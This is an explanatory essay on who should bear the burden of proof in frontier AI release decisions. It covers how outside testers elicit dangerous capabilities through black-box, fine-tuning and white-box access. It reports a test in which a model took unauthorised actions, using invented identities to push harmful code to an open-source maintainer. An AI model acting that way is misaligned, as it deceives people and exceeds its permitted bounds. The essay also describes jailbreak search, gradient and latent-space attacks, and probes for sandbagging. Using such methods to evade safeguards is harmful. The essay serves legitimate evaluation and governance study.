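# Would deeper outside access to frontier AI models remove the case for placing the burden of proof on developers?

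## What does it mean to burden a developer, and who are the outside testers?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable available. Their developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Outside testers from government institutes, nonprofits and private firms test some of the same models. Test results often leave room for doubt, and much writing on AI governance asks who should carry the burden of proof when they do. Either the developer would have to show that a model is safe enough, or the regulator would have to show that it is too dangerous. Many proposals place the burden on the developer. One argument for doing so, the asymmetry argument, is that developers know more about their models than anyone else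 and control how others can test them.

### One release decision, four burdens

Suppose a developer has finished a model, and a rule forbids releasing it without extra safeguards if it can carry out a long cyberattack unaided. A test team has the model attack a simulated company network and stops each attempt after 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, often counted to measure how much computing a test uses). The model never completes the attack, and the developer wants to release it. Nobody involved can say whether the model lacks the ability or the team stopped too early.

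The worry is realistic. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs a simulated network called The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. UK AISI reported in *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) that no model it tested completed the network on a budget below 30 million tokens. A team with a 10-million-token limit would have seen every model fail, including those that could complete the network with a larger budget.

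"Putting the burden on the developer" can mean four things. First, the developer may have to produce the evidence by designing attack scenarios, running the model through them and writing up the results. Second, it may have to pay for the evidence, whoever produces it. Third, it may have to give others access to gather their own evidence. That access might be limited to sending prompts, or it might extend to the model's internals and the company's files. Fourth, remaining doubt may count against the developer, so that the model stays unreleased after an inconclusive test.

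Lawyers call the duty to produce evidence the burden of production, and whoever carries it normally pays for the evidence too. The burden of persuasion determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. O'Connor (2005) used both terms to clarify what "burden of proof" means in *Schaffer v. Weast*, a US Supreme Court opinion about schooling for a disabled child. Which side carries the burden of persuasion can decide a case. In *Schaffer*, a hearing judge first placed it on the parents and ruled for the school district. After a federal court moved it to the district, the same judge found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents.

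In practice the two burdens tend to fall on the same party. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, an economic analysis of court procedure, explains that this is because a court cannot look for facts itself and has to rely on the parties to bring them. The court therefore gives one party the task of bringing evidence and lets that party lose if it brings none. A regulator with its own testing laboratory, by contrast, can look for the facts itself.

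Paying for tests should be considered separately because the costs add up. When the security company Irregular ran some of the cyber tests that AISI has written about, a single run cost under $1 on average for the easier challenges and close to $100 for a few of the hardest. Reliably estimating what a model can do at its best takes many challenges, each repeated many times.

The four burdens can also fall on different parties. A government institute could run every test at public expense on a model that the developer hands over, while the law still blocked release in case of doubt. Or a developer could do and pay for all the testing, yet remain free to release unless a regulator proved danger. Proposals do not always specify the arrangement. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would make developers responsible for demonstrating "safety cases", structured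 arguments with evidence that a system is safe enough, which clearly covers the burden of production. *Affirmative safety* (2024) comes closer to the burden of persuasion, since regulators could demand positive evidence that developers understand their systems and have adequate safeguards, and an absence of clear evidence of danger would no longer be enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) briefly makes the asymmetry argument that developers have "more and earlier information" than anyone else.

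### Thresholds and elicitation

The rule in the example is a dangerous-capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back release. Developers wrote early versions into their own policies. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At a "Critical" threshold, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy went further and committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote that policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* now sets out thresholds that would call for stronger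 protections as part of its recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI counts California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that built on company frameworks of this kind.

A threshold requires a yes-or-no judgment about an ability that testers can measure only roughly. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, "may have reached" the critical level for cybersecurity, and that the company was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was uncertain even though it had built the model and could test it however it liked. Anthropic had hoped that thresholds fixed in advance would give the industry clear points for joint action, but it now speaks of a "zone of ambiguity" around them, as AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy* reports.

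Much of the difficulty lies in elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Testers rewrite prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, let it try repeatedly, or train it further on the task. If they don't do this well enough, the result understates what the model can do, a failure called under-elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, says that a statement about what a model can do, without the elicitation method, is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It credits the testing company Apollo Research with the observation that models which fail a task with no tools and no worked examples often succeed when testers give them better support.

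About 8% of the tasks in UK AISI's suite of narrow cyber challenges were solved only when the budget was 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimated how long a cyber task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, the leading models could complete 80% of the time. For the same models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. More computing does not help everywhere, and on a health benchmark every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. These results suggest that testers can partly check for under-elicitation by raising the budget until the score stops rising, and treating any earlier score as a lower bound. This check covers only what the tester varied, so a score that no longer rises with more tokens may still jump when someone supplies a better tool or retrains the model.

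The effort a tester should make depends on who might later misuse the model. In a policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer promises to use "prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and agentic tool usage" to avoid underestimating a model. The reviewers gave the policy half marks on this point because the company had not shown that its efforts would match those of a real attacker.

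### Why a success settles more than a failure

If the model in the example had got through the network once, and the team had been able to repeat it, that would have shown the model was able to do it. The failures leave the question open, because a better-equipped team might have succeeded. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) quantifies this difference by comparing the hypothesis that some method will make the model produce the harmful output with the hypothesis that none will. A reproduced success multiplies the odds that such a method exists by 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the test reports a success falsely. If that chance is one in twenty, the odds rise twentyfold. When the output is rare, a clean result barely changes the odds, however many prompts the tester tried.

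Clean results are more informative about how often a model misbehaves. Kaur compares a riskier model that produces harm at rate *p* with a safer one that does so half as often. If *n* independent prompts all come back clean, the odds that the model is the riskier one are multiplied by [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ. With 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public benchmark, and *p* at one in a hundred, the odds fall about fourteenfold, which is substantial evidence. If *p* is one in a hundred thousand, 520 clean results barely change the odds, while a single harmful output nearly doubles them. Even 100,000 clean results cannot halve the odds if *p* is below about one in 70,000.

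Kaur concludes that neither a clean result nor an observed failure is always the stronger evidence, and that if the riskier model fails on one prompt in a hundred, a clean result is stronger evidence than one failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because a single failure also favours the safer hypothesis, though less strongly than no failures would. At that rate, the riskier model should fail about five times in 520 prompts. The comparison does not make clean results strong evidence that a model is below a threshold, because thresholds mostly concern whether a model can do something at all.

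Skill can at least partly rescue them. Kaur imagines a testing campaign that would succeed against nine in ten dangerous models and only one in ten safe ones. If such a campaign fails, the odds of danger fall ninefold after one run. The numbers are illustrative, and the hard part is knowing that the campaign would have caught nine in ten dangerous models. Nobody knew that in the release decision above. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, judged that tests were "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

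### Who tests from outside

The best-known outside testers work mostly by agreement with developers.

In the United States, outside testing falls to a small centre in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its remit, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, is to make "voluntary agreements" with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed such agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre had no statute of its own that June, when a House committee advanced a bill to give it one, Roll Call's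 *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. It receives $10 million a year from the federal government. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

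UK AISI is far larger. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, and tests leading models before and after release. AISI says its privileged view of developers' methods comes from early access and "close collaborations with AI companies". MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* reports that AISI tested 16 models in its first year "ahead of statutory powers", so it began without a legal right to demand them.

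METR, a US nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Donors provide most of its money, with some from UK AISI and a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses large quantities of free tokens from them, so developers bear part of the cost of its tests. As a private body, it cannot compel developers to cooperate, but they can voluntarily give it substantial access. For a study published in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

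Apollo Research specialises in scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. Its early funding was philanthropic, including a grant of about $2.2 million recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support*. By its own account, it ran evaluations for all the major developers in 2025. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. Apollo Research (2026) said that venture investors would fund a separate arm making tools to monitor AI agents, and that its priority customers would be companies at the frontier of building or using such agents. Apollo too depends on the consent of the firms it tests, and some of them could therefore become its clients.

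Commercial auditors are the least settled group. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profession of private auditors, both for-profit and nonprofit, who would check developers' safety claims against confidential information. It says that developers who now share non-public material usually do so under one-off contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. An auditor who depends on fees from the company being audited also has a reason to go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose these financial ties and want the field to look urgently for other ways to pay them.

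Suppose these testers had enough access, time and skill to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities without relying on the developer. Would there still be a case for making the developer produce the evidence, pay for it, open its systems, and have the decision go against it when doubt remains? Which of these four burdens would be hardest to justify?

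## Why is a developer's information advantage a reason to burden it?

The asymmetry argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer knows more than the regulator about whether its model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold, or can find out more cheaply.
2. The regulator cannot close that gap at reasonable cost by testing the model or demanding documents.
3. A developer that has to bring evidence will bring useful evidence, and the regulator can check it.
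4. When a developer could easily have shown that its model is safe enough and does not, its silence is a sign of danger.
5. The developer should therefore produce the evidence, and the decision should go against it if doubt remains.

Premise 1 concerns one particular fact, and a developer's general expertise does not guarantee that it knows that fact, as OpenAI's uncertainty about Astra showed. Premise 2 is the only one that deeper access threatens. Premise 3 requires someone who can catch a selective or careless submission. Deeper access helps the argument here, because a regulator that can run the model can also repeat the developer's tests. Premise 4 matters only for the burden of persuasion. It assumes that the developer of a safe model could have found reassuring evidence. If nobody knows how to find such evidence, a developer's failure to provide it is only weak evidence that the model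 is unsafe.

### How writers on AI state the argument

*Safety cases for frontier AI* makes the argument while comparing two ways to regulate. A regulator can write specific rules, such as a list of required tests, or let developers choose their own methods and defend them in a safety case. One of the six conditions the paper lists as favouring safety cases is that developers have much better access to relevant information and expertise than regulators, which makes it more efficient for developers to work out which safety practices are adequate. According to the paper, this probably holds for frontier AI because the companies employ so many of the experts. The paper adds that some tacit knowledge, which people have but struggle to write down, may be hard to convey even if the law requires sharing.

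The burden in that passage is the task of identifying good safety practices. Giving developers that task does not imply that the decision should go against them when the evidence is inconclusive. That stricter rule comes from the paper's definition of a safety case, under which a system is presumed unsafe until convincing arguments show otherwise. Safety cases include this presumption in any industry, even those where regulators have long experience.

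Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Principles to Rules* that a developer's employees are unusually well placed to draw out what their model can do. Companies can hire the best technical staff, and they know from experience which techniques work on their own models. This experience matters because the best method can differ considerably from one model to another. Schuett and colleagues conclude that governments should not yet prescribe detailed testing methods. They recommend that developers identify and develop safety practices while regulators oversee them closely and extract information and expertise from them.

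They also want governments to build expertise urgently, and they expect regulation to rely more on specific rules as that happens. Part of the developer's burden is therefore provisional in their version. They were writing in 2024, when the government testing institutes were new.

*Affirmative safety* relies less on developers' information advantage. It argues mainly from practice in other high-risk industries and from the idea that poor understanding of a system is itself a risk. It cites the physicist Richard Feynman's point about the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster that a fault which has not yet caused a catastrophe may still cause one unless engineers completely understand it. The paper proposes that regulators ask for evidence about a model's outputs, internals and training. One possible test is whether developers can predict how their system will behave in new situations. A developer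 that failed this test would have no information advantage on that point, but it would still have failed to make its case. Unlike the argument from asymmetry, this one applies even when developers know no more than anyone else.

### Facts that only one party knows

Courts have long used a similar argument. In a case the US Supreme Court decided in 1903 (opinion on FindLaw), the federal government had sued a railroad company for the value of 2.1 million feet of lumber cut from public land. An act of Congress allowed the company to take timber from public land next to its line, but only to build and repair its railway and telegraph. Neither side offered evidence of what the timber was for, and the lower courts ruled for the railroad. The Supreme Court reversed and put the burden of proof on the company. It reasoned that the means of proving the timber's purpose were "peculiarly within the knowledge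 and control" of the company, and that the government would have found it difficult or impossible to prove that the timber had been used for anything else.

This precedent gives the asymmetry argument only limited support. The government had already proved that it owned the land and that the railroad had received the timber, so the railroad had an initial case to answer. The Court also shifted only the burden of producing evidence. It warned against confusing this with the burden of proving the case on the balance of the evidence, which usually stays with the plaintiff. It justified the rule on the ground that the party with the burden must itself hold "full and plenary proof". Its example was a liquor seller, who can answer a charge of unlicensed trading by producing a licence. A developer rarely has such decisive proof that its model lacks an ability.

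Under the same opinion, when both sides have equal control over the means of proof, the burden falls on whoever asserts the negative. A developer that needs permission to release a model has to assert a negative, that the model cannot carry out the attack. The rule might then leave the burden on the developer even if the regulator had equal access. If developers could release models freely unless a regulator objected, the regulator would be asserting a positive, that the model is dangerous, and the rule would give no reason to burden the developer. Access can also weaken the doctrine itself. In *Schaffer*, the parents had a right to an independent expert evaluation at public expense, according to the passage quoted in Wrightslaw's *How Will Schaffer v. Weast Affect You?*

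### Who can produce the evidence more cheaply

Economists have asked which assignment of the burden costs least. In the model in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, both sides know what the evidence shows, and either can pay to present it. The side with the burden presents the evidence only when it is favourable, because presenting unfavourable evidence would be paying to lose. The other side never needs to present anything. The expected cost of burdening a party is therefore its cost of presenting evidence multiplied by the chance that the evidence supports it. Applied to a release decision, the regulator should carry the burden if:

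P(dangerous) × regulator's cost < P(safe) × developer's cost

Suppose that one model in five crosses the threshold, and that showing that a safe model is safe costs a developer $500,000. Showing that a dangerous model is dangerous costs the regulator $4 million without good access and $1 million with it. These figures are invented to illustrate how the rule works.

| Situation | Expected cost with the burden on the regulator | Expected cost with the burden on the developer |
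|---|---|---|
| Regulator lacks good access | 0.2 × $4 million = $800,000 | 0.8 × $500,000 = $400,000 |
| Regulator has good access | 0.2 × $1 million = $200,000 | 0.8 × $500,000 = $400,000 |
| Regulator has good access, but neither side knows the answer before testing | $1 million | $500,000 |

In the second row, access moves the burden to the regulator, even though the regulator's evidence still costs twice as much as the developer's. Dangerous models are uncommon in the example, so the regulator seldom has to prove anything. If three in five models crossed the threshold, the expected costs would be $600,000 for the regulator and $200,000 for the developer, and the burden would return to the developer.

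Early warning signs can also justify placing the burden on the defendant. In the paper's example, the plaintiff's costs are 50% higher than the defendant's and people obey the law 90% of the time. The plaintiff should then carry the burden unless the warning sign is at least six times as likely after wrongdoing as after lawful conduct. For an AI model, a high score on a cheap screening test could be such a sign.

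The third row drops the assumption that both sides already know what the evidence shows. This version fits AI better, because most of the work in a release decision is finding that out. Whoever carries the burden has to pay for the tests whether the result is good or bad, so the probabilities no longer matter and the burden should fall on whoever can test more cheaply. This is also more favorable to the asymmetry argument, since the argument from cost would disappear only if the regulator could test as cheaply as the developer.

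Hay's *Allocating the Burden of Proof* adds that the case for burdening a party weakens as the harm from wrongly deciding against that party grows. A wrong decision against a developer delays a useful model, while a wrong decision against the regulator releases a dangerous one. If the second mistake is much worse, the developer should carry the burden even where the regulator can test more cheaply.

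Hay also shows that shared knowledge can reverse the usual rule that plaintiffs must prove their claims. Suppose that both sides know whether a claim is good and that every claim goes to court. Nobody would bring a bad claim, so making plaintiffs prove the good ones would waste money. A developer applying to release a model is like the plaintiff. If the developer and the regulator both knew for certain which models were dangerous, developers would submit only safe ones, and it would be cheaper to make the regulator prove any objection. But this result depends on certainty. When plaintiffs can be unsure of their own claims, as developers often are about their models, bad claims reach court too.

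### What a developer's silence reveals

If everyone knows that a party holds the facts, they will assume the worst when it stays silent. Even a party with mildly bad news then does better to disclose it. Economists call this the unravelling argument. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) studies an arbitrator who has to rely on what two interested parties submit and cannot verify what they know. The unravelling argument fails here, since a silent party may know nothing. Shin still finds a simple rule for the arbitrator, which depends on how precise each party's information is likely to be.

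A short calculation shows why this matters for premise 4. Suppose the developer of a safe model would have convincing evidence of safety with probability *q*, and the developer of a dangerous model never would. If a developer offers no such evidence, the odds that its model is dangerous rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *q*), which is 10 when *q* is 0.9 but only 1.25 when *q* is 0.2. *q* is probably low for the claim that a powerful model lacks some harmful ability, because the *Singapore Consensus* judged that existing tests could not rule such abilities out. A developer's failure to prove that claim would then be weak evidence of danger, even if the developer knew a lot about its model in other respects.

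Shin's later work suggests that burdens on the parties can be useful even when the decision-maker is well informed. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties works better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. The arbitrator can learn more from contests that look inconclusive by choosing where to place the burden. In a draft of the same paper, Shin (1996) traced this result to increasing returns. As an interested party's information improves, each further improvement is worth more, which is not true for the arbitrator.

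By this reasoning, the developer's burden would still be useful even if a government laboratory knew as much as the companies. But Shin's model has two opposing parties, while in a release decision the developer argues that the AI model is safe and often nobody has the job of arguing that it is dangerous. To get the benefit Shin describes, a regulator might have to give that job to an auditor or a separate team of its own.

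### What the advantage consists of

Whether access would remove the developer's advantage depends on which part of it is at issue.

The simplest part of the information advantage is that the developer has the model. Full access removes this part, because outside testers can then run the model as freely as the developer does, repeat the developer's tests and design new ones.

Elicitation skill is harder to transfer. Schuett and colleagues note that companies can pay much higher salaries than other research institutions and give researchers unrestricted use of their models. An outside team with the same model may therefore elicit less from it. The team can narrow the gap by hiring experienced people and asking the developer which techniques work. Outsiders can also have an advantage over developers. UK AISI, for example, has access to models from several companies, so it can take a technique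 that worked on one model and try it on another.

Developers also know how they trained a model, what data they used and what their internal tests found. The law can require them to hand over documents, but it cannot easily make them share tacit knowledge. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* points out that a party receiving its opponent's files may not know which ones matter. It has no reason to believe the opponent's assurance that a file is useless, so it may have to spend time searching them all. Disclosure therefore makes evidence easier for the regulator to obtain, but still not as easy as it is for the developer.

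Developers also have more computing power than outside testers, which is a separate advantage from having more information. Outsiders who are allowed to test a model still need computing power to do so, and UK AISI found that some cyber abilities appear only with large computing budgets. A government can buy computing power or require the developer to supply it. The developer's larger supply is therefore a reason to make it pay for testing or provide the computing power, but doesn't show that it should also run the tests.

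The developer's head start comes from seeing results while a model is still in training. A law could give outsiders access earlier, and Schuett and colleagues suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. That would shorten the head start, perhaps to days, but the developer would still be the first to know what it planned to train next.

Even if outsiders had complete access to a model, the developer would still decide which checkpoint (a saved version from one point in training) they tested, and it could change the model afterwards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* sketches one way to deal with later changes. The developer describes the system and how people will use it, then allows a margin for a year of expected improvement in prompts and tools and for some further training. Once the model exceeds the margin, the developer has to prepare a new safety case. An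 outsider with access only to the old version could not tell when that had happened. The outsider would need a rule requiring the developer to report changes, and some way to check the reports.

### Grounds that do not depend on information

Even if the regulator knew everything the developer knows, there would still be reasons to burden the developer. The developer creates the risk by building and releasing the model, and it keeps the profit, while much of any harm would fall on other people. Schuett and colleagues expect market incentives to make developers spend too little on safety, especially if they believe the winner of a race will take the whole market. Frontier developers are also few, and rich enough to pay for testing. These points justify making them pay, whoever carries out the tests, but they do not settle who should lose when a test is inconclusive.

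The developer's incentive not to look for dangers bears more directly on that question. Thorough testing may delay a profitable product, while superficial testing is unlikely to. A developer that tests little has little to disclose, and it can still release its model if the regulator has to prove danger. A rule against releasing untested models would require the developer to test before selling. Outside testers weaken this argument to the extent that they can check for dangers the developer did not.

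Incentives can also be a reason not to burden the developer. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, treats litigation as a way to influence how people behave before any dispute arises. Sanchirico finds that a dispute about one party's conduct affects incentives most when the other party bears the burden. This finding favours burdening the regulator when the question is whether a developer took enough care. It applies less clearly when the question is what a finished model can do, because that is a fact about a product.

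### The objection that nobody can prove safety

Defenders of the developer's burden can argue that it would not block every release, even if nobody can prove that a model is safe, because developers would only have to provide evidence that the risk is acceptably low. *Affirmative safety* compares AI with nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect damage to its core less than once in 10,000 years. For AI, the paper proposes that regulators set a limit for each kind of risk, and its illustrative limit for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons is 1 in 100,000.

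The reply answers the objection as stated, but a practical difficulty remains. Reactor designers can draw on decades of records of how often parts fail, but nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes. No set of tests can directly measure a 1-in-100,000 chance of one, so a developer would have to combine test results with estimates of what attackers would try and how well its safeguards would hold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledged in 2024 that methods for doing this were at an early stage, and that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. It also found little empirical evidence that safety cases work in other industries, although practitioners mostly think they do.

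The weight of the duty depends on how certain the regulator has to be, which *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* treats as logically separate from who must present the evidence. A regulator could require a full programme of tests from the developer and allow release if the model was more likely than not to be below the threshold. A developer could realistically meet that duty. If the regulator demanded near certainty instead, a developer might run every known test and still be refused release. The rule would in effect ban models whose safety nobody can yet demonstrate. The developer's information advantage cannot justify such a ban, because the developer does not have the missing evidence either. The justification would have to be the harm that a mistaken release could cause.

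## What can a tester do with black-box, fine-tuning and white-box access?

Testing can close a regulator's information gap only if the developer gives the regulator enough access to the model. Suppose an outside team takes over the test in the release decision described earlier. The model has failed to break through the simulated company network, and the team wants to know whether the model lacks the ability or the test failed to detect it. Other models have succeeded at attacks of this kind. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first to solve UK AISI's cyber-attack simulation, according to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026). A newer model's failure would therefore need an explanation.

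The team's options depend on how a language model works. The model represents each token as a list of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. The weights, which the developer sets by training, determine what each layer does. The intermediate results are called activations. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) list five things an outsider might do: sample outputs, train the model further, inspect its internals, change them, or read about how the developer made it.

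### Plain queries

With the simplest black-box access, the team sends prompts and reads replies. It usually does this through an API, which lets its own software send thousands of prompts automatically. For the cyber test, the team writes a program that runs the model's commands on the simulated network, returns the results to the model and prompts it for the next command. The team can use every elicitation method described earlier except further training. It can also look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the model's safety training, for example by developing one on a different model whose weights are public and then trying it on this one.

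Bucknall and Trager found in 2023 that black-box access was enough for many of the evaluations researchers were then running, although it might not be enough for future models. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains its limits. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend heavily on which prompts they think of. Black-box tests have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). A developer that knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

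The team can't separate the parts of the system either. When an attempt ends in a refusal, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter, and in either case it doesn't show whether the model could have carried on. Brundage and colleagues report that very large models sometimes time out, and that when servers are overloaded, providers may switch to a weaker version without telling the tester. On a long attack, either problem could look like a lack of skill in the model.

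Plain queries carry a comparatively low security risk. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the dangers of different kinds of access as low, medium or high, though it offers these ratings as indicative only. The paper, written for RUSI, a British defence think tank, had Google's support and drew on 39 experts. Plain queries still allow distillation, in which someone collects enough answers to train an imitation of the model. The paper rates the risk of theft from this kind of access as medium, and the risk that someone uses it to get round the safeguards as high.

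### Queries with the safeguards off

A developer can clear up some of these ambiguities without showing the team any internals. It can supply a helpful-only model, switch off the filters on prompts and replies, and let the team read the raw chain of thought. If the helpful-only model gets through the network, the safety training was probably hiding the ability. If it fails too, the team can read its reasoning to see why. The model may have misread a tool's error message, which the team can fix, or never worked out how to reach the next machine. It may even have written that it was holding back. Access to several checkpoints also helps, because the team has reason to investigate further if an earlier version showed an ability that the final one does not.

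*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts all of this as black-box access, since the team still sees only text. This access rules out refusals as an explanation for failure, but not weak prompts or poor tools. The chain of thought can also mislead, because a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer. Charnock and colleagues say a developer could tell testers what techniques it uses to keep that reasoning faithful.

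Testers who assess a model's safeguards as well as its capabilities need information about its filters. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it gave government testers direct access to the scores its filters assigned. A tester who sees only "blocked" learns little from each attempt, whereas a score shows whether a change to the prompt brought the attack closer to success. The AI Security Institute said its work had benefited from in-depth access at both Anthropic and OpenAI, including non-public tools and details of safeguards.

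A model without safeguards is more dangerous to handle, because a malicious tester could ask it for help with a real attack and the model can also cause trouble by itself. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI ran a cyber test with internet access on and the provider's cyber safeguards off. Researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions. In one case, an agent used invented identities to try to persuade a maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic said failures in both security controls and model behaviour contributed, and it paused some external cyber evaluations. A sealed test network would have prevented the attempt on the open-source project, but testers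 would have learned less about what the model can do with internet access.

### Token probabilities

So far the team has seen only the tokens that the model picked. A developer can also reveal the scores behind each choice, known as logits, or the probabilities that follow from them. If zᵢ is the logit of token *i*, the model's probability of choosing it at the standard setting is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

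where the sum runs over all possible next tokens.

Suppose the attack depends on one ten-token command, and the model gives each correct token a probability of one half. The chance that it writes the whole command is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. A team that can only sample outputs would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once. A team that can also see token probabilities can calculate the one-in-1,000 figure by running the command through the model once. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne note that using token probabilities makes results less noisy and saves computing (*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, 2025). Charnock and colleagues add that this access can partly make up for a short testing period.

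However, the calculation covers only one exact wording. Other commands might work just as well, and a complete attack takes many steps that depend on how the network responds. Token probabilities are therefore most useful for short, decisive steps and for questions with a fixed set of answers. A tester can learn little from them about whether a different tool or further training would help.

They also leak commercial secrets. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who collects enough of them may be able to work out a model's size and details of its architecture. Developers have an incentive to hide such details because improvements in architecture let them get more performance from the same computing power.

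### Fine-tuning on the tester's own data

Fine-tuning access lets the team change the model. In the ordinary, supervised version, the team writes examples of good behaviour, such as solved steps from other simulated networks. The developer's servers then adjust the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

L = −Σ log p(token of the solution | the text before it)

The loss falls as the model gives the team's solutions higher probability. Fine-tuning can also use reinforcement learning, in which the team supplies a score instead of a solution, such as one point for each machine the model takes over. Either way, the team then tests the trained model on a network that was not in the training data. If it succeeds where the original model failed, the earlier test may not have drawn out everything the original model could do.

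The team could also have taught the model something new. The model probably had most of the skill already if a few dozen examples are enough, but it may have learned the skill from the examples if it needs tens of thousands. A release decision should depend on whether an attacker could do the same training. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning especially valuable for testing models that users can modify themselves, either because the weights are public or because the company sells fine-tuning as a service. If a developer keeps the weights secret and sells no such service, the relevant attacker is someone who has stolen the weights. A dangerous-capability threshold should therefore specify whether it covers what a model can do after further training.

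Fine-tuning can also miss an ability if the training data is poor or the training run is too short. The interface can cause the same problem. Charnock and colleagues specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning, and a filter that removed harmful training examples would remove the material a cyber test needs. Bucknall and Trager wanted developers to explain their fine-tuning procedure in detail, which a team would need to know to judge whether a failed run was evidence that the model lacked the ability.

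Hurel and colleagues rate write access, the ability to change a model's internals, as the riskiest kind of access. They give it a high risk rating for tampering with the model, bypassing its safeguards, turning it to harmful use and keeping access after the agreed period. The rating covers everything from fine-tuning to direct editing of the weights, so it probably overstates the danger of training a temporary copy that only the testers can use. Hurel and colleagues recommend fine-tuning in an isolated environment.

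### Activations, gradients and custom training objectives

A team with white-box access can observe and change the computation inside the model. Gradients are the most useful addition for finding attacks. A gradient shows how much a small change to a weight or to part of the input would affect the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning also uses gradients, but the developer's servers compute them and the tester never sees them.

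To look for a jailbreak with gradients, the team picks a target, such as a reply that begins with a working attack command. It computes which changes to the prompt would most increase the target's probability, tries the most promising ones and repeats. This replaces much of the guesswork in a black-box search. The team can also change activations directly while the model is running, which researchers call a latent-space attack. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a customer typing prompts could not make the same change, so the result is better evidence of what a thief with the weights could do.

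Activations may also help to explain a failure. The team could record them while the model fails because it was told to, and again while it fails at tasks that are too hard for it. It could then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart and run it on activations from the failed network attack. Charnock and colleagues cite research suggesting that probes may help to identify sandbagging. But the probe could learn some other difference between the two sets, such as the presence of the instruction, and then misclassify a model that deliberately underperforms without being told to.

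A team that can set its own training objective might use the loss L = L_solution + λ × L_refusal, where the second term penalises refusals and λ sets the weight of that penalty. It can also freeze parts of the model so that training changes only the rest. This allows more precise experiments than ordinary fine-tuning, in which the team chooses the examples but the developer chooses the objective.

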